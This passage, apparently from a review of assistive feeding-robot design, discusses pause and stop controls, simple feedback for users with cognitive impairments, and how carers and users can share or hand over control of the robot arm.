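What the robot does when the user lets go matters even more. In Collier and colleagues' system, the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, so letting go was a natural way to pause it. But holding the stick is tiring. Hoegerman and colleagues' system, by contrast, can wrongly interpret a rest as permission to continue. As a compromise, one press could start each movement and another could pause it, so that the user can rest their hand during the movement without affecting the robot.

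A tired user also has less attention for checking the robot. A light or sound that comes on only when the user must make a decision is less demanding than constantly changing percentages.

### Cognitive impairment

The preference studies provide little evidence about people with cognitive impairments. Kim and colleagues, for instance, required participants to pass a cognitive screening test. According to *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022), having to trigger every bite is difficult for many users with cognitive impairments.

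*WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding robot that uses wearable sensors to time bites, so it can wait while the person is still chewing. The user sets only how readily the robot moves forward. After tests with 15 people without motor impairments, two people with motor impairments tried it successfully. Neither test addressed cognitive impairment, but the system gives the user one less decision to make at each bite.

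For these users, a simple signal such as the name or picture of the chosen object will probably work better than probabilities or a curve in the arm's path meant to show which object it chose. One stop button that always does the same thing is easier to remember than separate controls for pausing, cancelling and undoing. After every stop, the robot could offer to undo its action by asking a question such as "Put it back?" Someone else may have to watch for mistakes that the user does not recognize.

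### Carers at the controls

Carers also helped with the meals at home by preparing some of the food, moving equipment out of the arm's way and noticing which vegetables the fork could pick up. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised the man's independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning that someone still had to be on hand. The man expected his carers to feed him whenever setting up the robot took too long, and thought that would be reasonable.

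The robot can also mistake a carer for the user. Jenamani and colleagues' system switches to a safety state if it detects a face outside the area where the user's head should be, such as that of a carer standing behind the user. Goal inference needs a similar safeguard. If a carer takes the joystick to move the arm away from a lamp, the software should not treat the movement as evidence that the user wants the cup.

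The user and the carer should both be able to stop the robot at any moment. FEAST has separate emergency buttons for the user and the researcher, and a carer could use the second one. The case for letting the carer restart the robot is weaker, because Yang and Patel's results suggest that people feel less in control when a third party operates it, and that their preferences depend on how much they trust that person.

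Douglas and colleagues' simulated kitchen suggests one way to share control of a robot. One person could ask another to take over a robot for a single action. The second person had to accept, and control returned automatically when the action was finished. At home, a user could ask a carer to free a stuck fork in the same way, then go on eating without having to ask for the robot back. A light or spoken message could indicate who was in control.
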